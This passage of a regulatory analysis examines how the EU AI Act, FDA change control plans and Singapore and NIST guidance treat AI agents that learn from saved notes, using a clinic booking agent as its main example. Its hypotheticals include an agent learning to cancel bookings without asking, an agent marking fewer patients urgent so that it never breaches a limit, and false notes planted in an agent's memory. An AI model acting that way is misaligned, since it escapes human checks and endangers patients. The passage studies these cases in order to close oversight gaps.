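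An agent that saves notes probably counts as learning under the Act, even if its weights are frozen. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A rule saved in the agent's notes can change how it carries out its functions, just as a change to its weights can. Recitals help courts interpret the law but create no duties themselves.

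Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a clinic's booking agent might predict that certain patients will miss appointments and give them the least convenient times. They then miss more appointments, which the agent treats as confirmation. The duty covers only part of the problem of misevolution. It may not cover the customer service agent that learned to give away refunds, because that agent learned from real customer ratings rather than from its own biased outputs.

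The same article lists defences against attacks, including manipulation of training data. But the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", so planting a false note in an agent's memory doesn't clearly count as manipulating training data. Article 15's broader duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs probably covers planted notes.

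Article 14 requires human oversight to match a high-risk system's risks, "level of autonomy" and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to override or reverse its outputs and stop it safely. The article does not distinguish between work that someone requested and work the system started. It also covers the system's outputs rather than what the system has learned, so a receptionist who reverses a bad booking may leave in place the rule that caused it.

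### When a change needs a new assessment

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change made after release counts as one if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

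Under the EU AI Act, an unplanned change needs no new assessment if it affects neither the system's compliance with the Act's requirements nor its intended purpose. Article 43 adds an explicit exemption for systems that keep learning. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

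For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment and education, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. The same company can therefore write the plan for future changes and judge whether that plan is acceptable.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels research centre, points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad one leaves room for more changes later. CERRE argues that learning must still stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the project support or input.)

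Even a well-planned change to one system can cause problems in others that use its output. In CERRE's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two now receive scores from a different distribution than the one used to validate them, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The risk to patients has changed without a substantial modification to any of the three systems.

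The Act also determines who is responsible for a change. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. So does a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. CERRE considers this second rule poorly suited to agents, because an agent connected to a company's records might begin to do high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone having chosen that purpose.

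### What applies now

Many of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Definitions and most of the banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
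| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment postponed Articles 14 and 15, among other rules, but not Article 43. Article 43 has little practical effect yet because the assessment it requires tests compliance with rules that don't apply until 2027 or 2028.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent built to learn arguably keeps the same design however much its behaviour changes, so one released before the duties begin might go on learning for years without coming under the rules.

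The mail assistant from earlier sections would probably not be high-risk. Its provider would have transparency duties, but the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users.

### Change plans for medical software in the United States

The FDA's version of this idea is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device, and the FDA reviews both together. Congress wrote these plans into statute in 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what they should contain. It is guidance, not binding law, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the underlying statutes and regulations.

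A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs from one type of camera, and wants to add two more camera types.

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, here the two new cameras.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect images, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, such as missed cancers on darker skin, and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

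Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can retrain the software and run the promised tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

The guidance is voluntary, but an authorised plan has legal consequences. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, an update must follow the plan exactly, and a company that departs from the protocol or makes a change the plan doesn't describe needs a new submission. The FDA also recommends a "limited number" of specifically described modifications (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025), so it seems to leave less room for a broad plan than the wording of the EU exemption does. The plans cover only changes to a device, not how independently it acts or whether it starts its own work.

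### A scheduling agent in a clinic

Suppose a clinic uses an appointment-booking agent that learns from receptionists' corrections. If it did nothing else, it would probably fall outside both the US and EU rules. US law excludes software for a health-care facility's administration, including appointment schedules, from the definition of a medical device. Under the amended EU Act, systems used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health.

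The answer could change if the agent also read referral letters and decided how soon each patient should be seen. A mistake might then delay treatment, and a regulator could classify that function as a medical device. Assuming both sets of rules apply to this version, the table sorts what the agent might learn by whether its developer could describe the change in advance.

| What the agent learns | Could a plan describe it? | Why |
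|---|---|---|
| Knee examinations take 25 minutes, not 15 | Yes | The plan can set a permitted range and a test for overrunning clinics |
| Which patients tend to miss appointments | Yes | The developer can specify the data, the retraining schedule and accuracy checks for different groups |
| One doctor does not see children on Fridays | Yes | The plan can allow rules of this type and require staff to confirm each one |
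| "Follow-up appointments can wait" | Only in part | The developer can expect rules about priority, but not their content |
| To message patients about their symptoms | No, unless planned as a new function | It changes what the system is for |
| To cancel bookings without asking | No, unless planned and assessed | It removes a human check that the assessment may have relied on |

The rule about follow-up appointments is the hardest case. Suppose a doctor is ill for a week, and receptionists move three routine follow-ups to make room for new patients. The agent stores this as a general rule, without recording that the doctor was ill. A month later, it delays a check on a surgical wound by three weeks. The receptionists never meant to change the clinic's medical priorities, and the developer could not have listed this rule in its plan. The rule might well be a substantial modification under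 the EU Act, but someone would have to notice it before the Act could be applied.

### Rules and guidance written for agents

The amended EU Act mentions agents in a list of codes that describe what outside assessors are qualified to assess. One code covers machine-learning systems "that learn from their environment", and a separate code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The first code excludes anything covered by the second, so an agent that learns falls under the agentic code alone. These codes bind the authorities that register assessors but create no safety duties for the agents.

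Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. The framework is voluntary. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It addresses autonomy directly, for example by recommending limits on an agent's tools and human approval at important points. It has no separate headings for proactivity or learning, although its advice to keep monitoring agents after deployment would help catch some learned changes.

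In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It aims to produce voluntary standards, with an emphasis on security, ways for agents to work together, and agents' identity and authority. These topics mainly concern autonomy. A reliable identity would show which agent cancelled an appointment and on whose behalf, but not that the agent had learned to cancel appointments since its last test.

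None of these documents treats all three properties separately. The EU Act comes closest, with separate provisions on autonomy and learning. The documents cover proactivity least, so a provider could appear to comply with Article 14 by giving staff a stop button, even if the agent does much of its work after they have gone home. A regulator might reply that this isn't the effective oversight the article requires, but a rule about unrequested work would make the duty clearer.

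### Can a general agent have a change plan?

Advance plans seem to suit narrow systems better than general agents. The six examples in the 2024 version of the FDA's guidance include software for skin lesions, for ventilator settings and for checking the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Each has a defined task, so a developer can say what will change and which measurement would reveal a problem. A general agent can store a sentence about almost anything, so its developer can't list in advance everything it might store.

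General-purpose systems also tend to lack a baseline for comparison. As CERRE explains, the substantial-modification rule compares a system with an assessed baseline, but a general-purpose assistant that isn't high-risk has never had such an assessment. An autonomy certificate would provide a baseline of a kind, but it would go out of date in the same way.

One reply is that a plan could limit the agent's permissions and specify tests for its updates instead of predicting its behaviour. The clinic's developer might allow the agent to learn any scheduling rule on three conditions. The harness would refuse to book an urgent patient more than 14 days ahead, the agent could never give itself new tools, and each new rule would have to pass an update check and be rolled back if it later caused harm. The developer could write these conditions down before release without knowing what the agent will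 learn.

This approach fits the wording of the EU exemption reasonably well, since a provider could define the permitted changes by their limits. It fits less well with the FDA's preference for a few specific modifications. The limits would also have to depend on facts that the agent can't alter. For example, the 14-day limit works if the referring doctor decides which patients are urgent, but an agent that makes this decision itself can learn to mark fewer patients as urgent and so never break the limit.

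Tests also leave a gap. Suppose the agent handles 500 saved urgent referrals without a dangerous delay. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by 500, at 95% confidence). In a hospital group with 5,000 urgent referrals a year, that would mean up to about 30 dangerous delays annually. This estimate assumes that next year's referrals resemble the saved ones and that the agent stops learning after the test.

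Limits can prevent a late booking or an unauthorised message, but they work less well when the harm depends on what a rule means for a particular patient. The wound check was not marked urgent, so the agent could delay it by three weeks without breaking any limit in the plan.
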